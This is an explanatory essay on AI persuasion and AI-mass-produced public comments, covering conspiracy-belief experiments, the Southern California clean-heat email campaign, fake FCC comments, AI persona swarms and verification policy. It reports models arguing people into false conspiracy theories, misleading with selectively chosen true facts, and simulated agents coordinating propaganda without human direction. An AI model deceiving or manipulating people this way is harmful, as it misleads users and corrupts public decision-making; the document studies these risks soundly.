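In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that a conversation with an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. This is the best-known evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs, and it was encouraging because it suggested that people who hold false beliefs still respond to evidence. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of such conversations, in which belief fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

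In those trials the AI argued against the theories. Costello and another team have since tested whether it can also promote them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers allowed the models to lie except where noted.

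| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage when the AI could lie. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, participants even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But very large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

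Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to refute them. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the rest, it still increased belief somewhat, mostly with true statements. For example, a model can mention a real government cover-up without saying that it had nothing to do with the theory. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such an argument might find no errors.

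GPT-5.2 mostly did not promote conspiracy theories. When the researchers instructed it to, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists being used to promote such theories. This protects ordinary users of a company's chatbot, but it does little against someone who wants to mislead people, because that person can choose a more compliant model. GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without safeguards.

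Costello and colleagues also found that a second AI conversation, held after the experiment to correct the false claims, could undo the damage. In the first study, it left people believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But participants were corrected immediately and learned that the first AI had misled them, both of which are rare when a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary life. The result could also be explained by uncertain people tending to agree with whichever AI spoke last.

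The advantage for truth was clearer in what people said they would post in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22. After an AI argued for a theory, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by at most 9 points, and even that could be due to chance. People are apparently more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

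### When it makes sense to ignore arguments

A person who can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones could decide not to be moved by either. Almost ten years before ChatGPT, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) explained in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* why this can be reasonable. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they disliked it. Alexander defended people who lack this skill. He had read unorthodox books about ancient history and found them convincing, then found their critics' replies equally convincing, and then the replies to those critics. He decided that in a field he didn't know, finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was correct, and that he should stay with what most specialists thought.

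In probability theory, a good-looking argument that should raise a reader's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 56% is weak evidence. If an AI could defend any claim equally well, true or false, its arguments would be no evidence at all, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

A policy of ignoring convincing arguments can also stop people from correcting false beliefs. Suppose someone holds 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true, and an AI can argue convincingly against half of her true beliefs and 90% of her false ones. If she accepts every convincing argument, she loses 40 true beliefs and corrects 18 false ones, leaving her right on 58 questions. If she ignores them all, she stays right on 80 but keeps 18 false beliefs that she had good reason to drop.

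Suppose instead that only 50 of her beliefs were true at the start. She would end up right on 70 questions if she gave in to the arguments, but on only 50 if she ignored them. With these numbers, ignoring arguments is the better policy only for people who are already right more than about 64% of the time. It works for Alexander because he falls back on what specialists think. For someone whose opinions come from a conspiracy website, the same habit prevents the kind of conversation that Costello and colleagues found most useful. It can also harm a field if specialists adopt it, because then nobody would follow a good argument against the accepted view.

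People show little sign so far of discounting arguments because AI can produce them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not change their effect, even though most participants believed the label.

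Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which participants were more receptive to an opposing view, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers one explanation. Its participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an LLM that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more. This is almost the opposite of Alexander's policy, since they argued less but were still convinced.

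The evidence that people resist AI persuasion is weaker. In the conspiracy experiments, people who used AI often were harder to persuade in either direction, while those who trusted it more were easier to persuade. Frequent users may have learned to be careful, or they may have differed from other people from the start. Velez and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people from its political arguments. Such a lesson improves judgement only if it makes people more sceptical of false claims than of true ones.

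People may also object to AI persuasion and still be persuaded by it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people in the US and the UK thought worse of political outreach when it tried to persuade them, and also when a campaign used AI for it. A campaign might therefore lose goodwill even while its arguments persuade people.

### From one listener to a public

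Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion involve one person and one AI in private, but in public debate other people answer back, journalists investigate, and a voter may hear from several AI systems that disagree. No experiment has randomly assigned AI persuaders to whole towns or countries and compared how well people reasoned afterwards.

The conspiracy results suggest what could happen when both sides use AI. Suppose 1,000 people each start with a belief of about 55 out of 100 in the same false theory, and the unprotected GPT-4o argues for it with half of them and against it with the other half. The average would rise only to about 56, but belief would be near 69 in the first group and near 43 in the second. An opinion poll that reported only the average would not show that people who had agreed now differed by about 26 points. If someone arranged for everyone to hear both sides instead,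 much of this division might disappear.

AI conversations can also leave people better informed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. They point out that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading, so the effect of AI depends on what it replaces. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Cheap persuasion may also help a small charity compete with a rich one. But if audiences can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of what they hear depends mainly on the companies that build the models and whoever writes the instructions.

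Agreement is a poor measure of how well a public reasons. Argyle et al. found that AI messages could make some people's political attitudes more moderate, but had weaker and less consistent effects on their respect for opponents' democratic rights. To test reasoning directly, an experiment could give people a mixture of sound and unsound arguments before and after weeks of exposure to AI persuasion, and count how often they accepted each kind. Unlike a change in average opinion, the results would show whether people had become more gullible, more stubborn or better at telling the two kinds apart.

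## Mass-produced comments in public debate

Besides persuading people in individual conversations, campaigners can use AI to make it look as if thousands of people share an opinion. Officials who invite comments on a proposed rule are especially vulnerable to this because they usually know little about the commenters beyond a name and a few paragraphs of text.

### What officials learn from many voices

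A board that receives 1,000 letters against a rule will probably conclude that many residents oppose the rule and that so many people must have good reasons. If an advocacy group wrote one letter that 1,000 residents agreed to send, the board is right about the opposition but has seen only one set of reasons. If the letters were sent in residents' names without their consent, the board has learned nothing about those residents' views.

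The effect of a shared source can be calculated. Suppose each letter estimates what the rule would cost a household, and each estimate is somewhat wrong. As with AI reviewers, averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones, such as a mistake in a leaflet that all the writers used. If the correlation between any two writers' errors is *r*, the variance (a measure of spread) of the average of *n* letters is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one letter. For *m* independent letters, it would be 1/*m* times. The average of *n* correlated letters is therefore about as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

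| Correlation between writers | Worth of 1,000 letters | Worth of 20,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 952 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between letters is *r*, no number of them can count for more than 1/*r* independent letters. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 letters count for about as much as 10 independent ones, and another 19,000 add almost nothing. Nobody can measure *r* by reading the letters. Officials can guess at it from the wording, since copied letters look alike, but an LLM can word every letter differently.

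Readers who don't realize that many comments come from one source become far too confident in the claim those comments support. Suppose each comment is weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent comments should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 86%. If one person wrote all ten, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 55%.

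### 20,000 emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heaters and charged a fee on gas ones. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Its board received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, compared with a handful of comments on most agenda items, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology.

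A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people in the region. Even if each email came from a different person, only about 4% of the people approached took part. A campaign with a large enough address list can therefore fill a board's inbox even when almost everyone it contacts is indifferent.

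The emails made the agency's staff suspicious. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, describes one that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments, and only five replied. Two had sent the email and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

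Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails, either. Planning Magazine reports that the agency identified the emails by their language patterns and metadata but did not definitively conclude that they were AI-generated. Clevinger says CiviClick used no AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. An adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial.

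The unproven version still appeared in *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2026 analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. The analysis quoted a group of local government associations that wanted to protect public debate from fabricated evidence. They said that a consultant had used AI to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of them. Three people had said they were unaware of the emails, and nobody had confirmed the associations' claim.

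The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". But the board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules. One board member said he voted no because of the burden on homeowners and small businesses (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025). Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive without swaying most of the board,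 but there is no proof that they were.

Some of the opposition was evidently real. Emails released by South Coast AQMD (2025) include one from the owner of a rental house built in 1960, who wrote that electric appliances would require new wiring, a new electrical panel and repairs to the outside walls. Officials can check a claim like that and perhaps make an exception for old houses. They have more trouble finding such an email among twenty thousand suspicious ones, and are less likely to believe it.

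In March 2026, state and local politicians asked California's Attorney General to investigate who had funded AI astroturf campaigns and whose names the campaigners had used without consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer letters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters against a similar rule came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent a comment. In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended that the rule start a year late. The oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year, but the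 Council did not say how it used the money. It isn't clear how much the letters influenced the staff, but where few people normally write in, even 85 letters can look like strong local feeling.

### Faking public support before LLMs

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposed repeal of net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A group representing broadband companies had spent $4.2 million, about 49 cents per comment, to generate 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted 7.7 million against it.

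The firms that the broadband group hired were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead they copied names and addresses they already had, and one used stolen data that had been posted online. Campaigns could therefore already submit many comments under false identities easily without LLMs. The weak point was the text of the comments, and Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the scheme came to light because it was relatively crude.

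LLMs remove much of that weakness. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to submit almost 1,000 comments to the website of Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* reports that volunteers could not tell them from real ones. Current models write far better than GPT-2. AI mainly adds variety to the methods of 2017, since it can write different plausible reasons for each borrowed name. This makes letters that are almost perfectly correlated seem nearly independent to a reader.

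Submitting more comments does not necessarily bring more influence. The broadband group submitted about 400 times as many as CiviClick's campaign, but according to its internal documents, it mainly wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A local board that rarely receives comments may be easier to influence than a national regulator that receives millions from both sides.

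Medical journals have had a related problem with letters to the editor, which are short, count as publications and often appear without full peer review. In 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour saw a letter criticising a trial he had just published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The letter cited research he had co-written as evidence against him. He and his colleagues looked at letters across many journals and found that the number of authors who suddenly began publishing many letters had risen sharply since 2023. The timing suggests that LLMs contributed, but a count of letters can't show which ones an LLM wrote or which ones made a sound point.

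### AI personas that hold conversations

Unlike a letter to an agency, an AI persona on social media can reply to objections, remember past conversations and gain followers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about large groups of such personas in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Science published their article in January 2026, according to UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, can work across several platforms and need little human oversight.

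Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus". People often judge what is reasonable by what others around them seem to think, so personas in many communities could make a fringe view look popular in all of them. The average of many people's guesses can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the guesses are largely independent. A thousand personas run by one operator add at most one independent judgement. The researchers also fear that swarms could harass critics until they leave public life, and could fill the web with text that developers then use to train new AI systems.

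All of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. Much depends on whether platforms keep rewarding posts that attract attention, and users may turn to smaller groups or established news outlets instead. Schroeder and colleagues also describe an earlier campaign, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run accounts on Twitter in 2016. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

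USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents, ten of them assigned to promote a fictitious candidate. The ten coordinated without human direction, and a version with 500 agents gave consistent results. The other 40 agents played ordinary users, so the simulation doesn't show whether people would have been fooled.

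The real campaigns that investigators have found are less impressive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. Some posed as Americans and posted links to genuine news stories about electricity prices. Most posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts. People planned the work and wrote the prompts, so it was not an autonomous swarm. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and one of the networks had attacked the company directly. It also mainly sees operators who use its own models.

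OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a different method, in which AI-written posts promoted a supposed expert institute whose website contained copied and falsely attributed academic work. Readers who trust research because it looks scholarly are an obvious target.

Much of the coordinated activity on social media is still simple repetition. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied Chinese-language accounts that appeared among Japanese-language posts on X. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 734,173 of these accounts published about 495 million posts using text repeated across several accounts. The content was overwhelmingly non-political. In the large cascades of replies and reposts the team could observe, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts, and X had suspended 97% of the accounts when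 the team checked. But a search for repeated text would miss personas that write something new each time.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found signs of more varied work among fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. In 2026, 72% of the posts from a few unusual accounts contained original content, compared with 10% for the whole group. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, expects people and AI to run campaigns together, because effective campaigns still need local contacts. Known cases look more like this than like fully autonomous swarms. However, these are only the campaigns that someone detected, so more skilful ones may be missing from the record.

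### AI that helps people take part

AI tools can also help people write genuine comments. The California Assembly committee notes that AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities who want to comment or prepare testimony. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning system to oppose a mosque proposed near their home. They then built Objector, a service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts letters and speeches. It gives residents without a lawyer some of the help that developers can pay for. But experts warned that such services could bring planning to a halt, which could happen even if every objection were honest. Mathematicians had the same problem with OpenAI's October release, which contained more good arguments than they had time to read.

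Officials can also use AI to read comments. A person who spent two minutes on each of 20,000 emails would need about 670 hours. In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials did. Such a tool could save a great deal of work, but one that looks for common themes may miss a rare and useful point, such as the one about the wiring of a house from 1960.

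AI could also check some claims in comments. Several people told the Southern California board that its rules were a mandate, but officials replied that customers could still have bought gas appliances. A program with access to the rules could have pointed this out to each writer within seconds. It couldn't have settled whether the fee was fair to people with little money, which was a large part of the dispute.

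The best-known experiment used AI to help people find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science a system they had built called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a divisive political question. An LLM drafted several statements for the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them, so the system could choose one with broad support. The members then criticised the chosen statement and the LLM revised it.

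Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The revised statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms. But the preference was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

Others have since tried AI with larger groups. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's proposals, and Google's AI tools helped summarise the results. The participants agreed on many of the proposals, but people may find it easier to agree on a wish list than on a rule that costs some of them money.

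These methods work best where the organisers control who takes part. Tessler and colleagues recruited their participants, and each person wrote one opinion. If one lobbyist posed as 60 of the 100 participants in an open consultation, an AI mediator designed to write a widely acceptable statement would probably produce one that suited the lobbyist. Someone reading an accurate summary of 20,000 emails would also learn what the emails contained but not who had sent them.

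The institutions that benefit are often not the ones that are harmed. A national government can develop a tool for reading comments and pay analysts to test it, but small towns have much less help. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon described a hypothetical city of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 30,000 automated comments two days before a vote, with three or four from real residents among them. At a minute each, those comments would take 500 hours to read. A free, well-tested reading tool would help such a town more than it would help a large agency. So far, the documented harm from fake comments has mostly fallen on regulators and on the people whose names campaigners used, while the people who wanted the comments sent have benefited.

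### Checking who is speaking

An agency can ask commenters to confirm that they wrote to it, but this can work poorly months later. When the Southern California agency tried it, only two of the 172 comments it checked were confirmed. If it had counted only confirmed comments, it would have discarded the other 170, including any from real people who ignored the message. Confirmation should work better when the comment is submitted, because a genuine commenter is then expecting a message. The agency is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. Such a system would stop someone who has only a list of names, but not someone who also controls the email accounts.

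Replying to the sender is another easy check. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails that CiviClick had helped to produce about a gas pipeline, and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. This problem wasn't apparent from the text of the emails, though a commissioner can't reply to 20,000 people this way.

California has also passed a law, written by Cabaldon and signed on September 30, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as "persons" who may comment or request records. The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation".

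The law may do little about the case that prompted it. If CiviClick used no AI, as Clevinger says, the new ban would not have covered its emails even if every name was false. Agencies may use certain tools to check for AI, but the Assembly committee says these cover images, audio and video, which leaves out ordinary emailed letters. The committee also noted that no agency currently treats AI systems as people, so it was unsure what the law would change.

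Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have to invade commenters' privacy to learn which comments were human, although people may speak at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an awkward request by calling it AI-generated. It also worried about journalists and researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. An amendment protected personal use of AI, but the limit on volume could still apply to these journalists and researchers, whose work is useful but involves an unusually large number of requests.

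Stricter identity checks would stop more fakes but also exclude more real people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no official identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting people post anonymously after proving once that they are human, with repeated checks and perhaps a small fee, though even a small fee is harder on a poor resident than on a lobbyist.

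### Weighing reasons instead of counting letters

Agencies could also make mass comments less rewarding by ignoring how many times a claim is repeated. Staff would use AI to help reduce the comments to a list of distinct claims, then answer each claim once. Twenty thousand emails saying that heat pumps are expensive would then have no more effect than one good email with evidence. Commenters could often remain anonymous, since officials can find out what it costs to rewire an old house without knowing who raised the question.

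Judging comments by their reasons rather than their number would lose some useful information. Elected officials reasonably want to know how many people a rule would hurt and how strongly those people feel, which they can't learn from a list of arguments. Judging by reasons also favours people who write well, though AI help with drafting could narrow that gap. And campaigns would adapt by mass-producing reasons instead of letters. If an LLM wrote 500 different technical objections and staff needed three hours to answer each, the replies would take 1,500 hours, even if every objection was wrong.

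An agency that wants to know how many residents oppose a rule would do better to survey a random sample. A survey of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if everyone answers. Because the agency chooses whom to ask, a campaign can't add respondents, although it can still try to persuade the public. Officials could then use the comments to find problems they had missed. Low response rates would be a problem, as they were with the 172 emails, so the agency would have to pay people to telephone or visit those who didn't reply.
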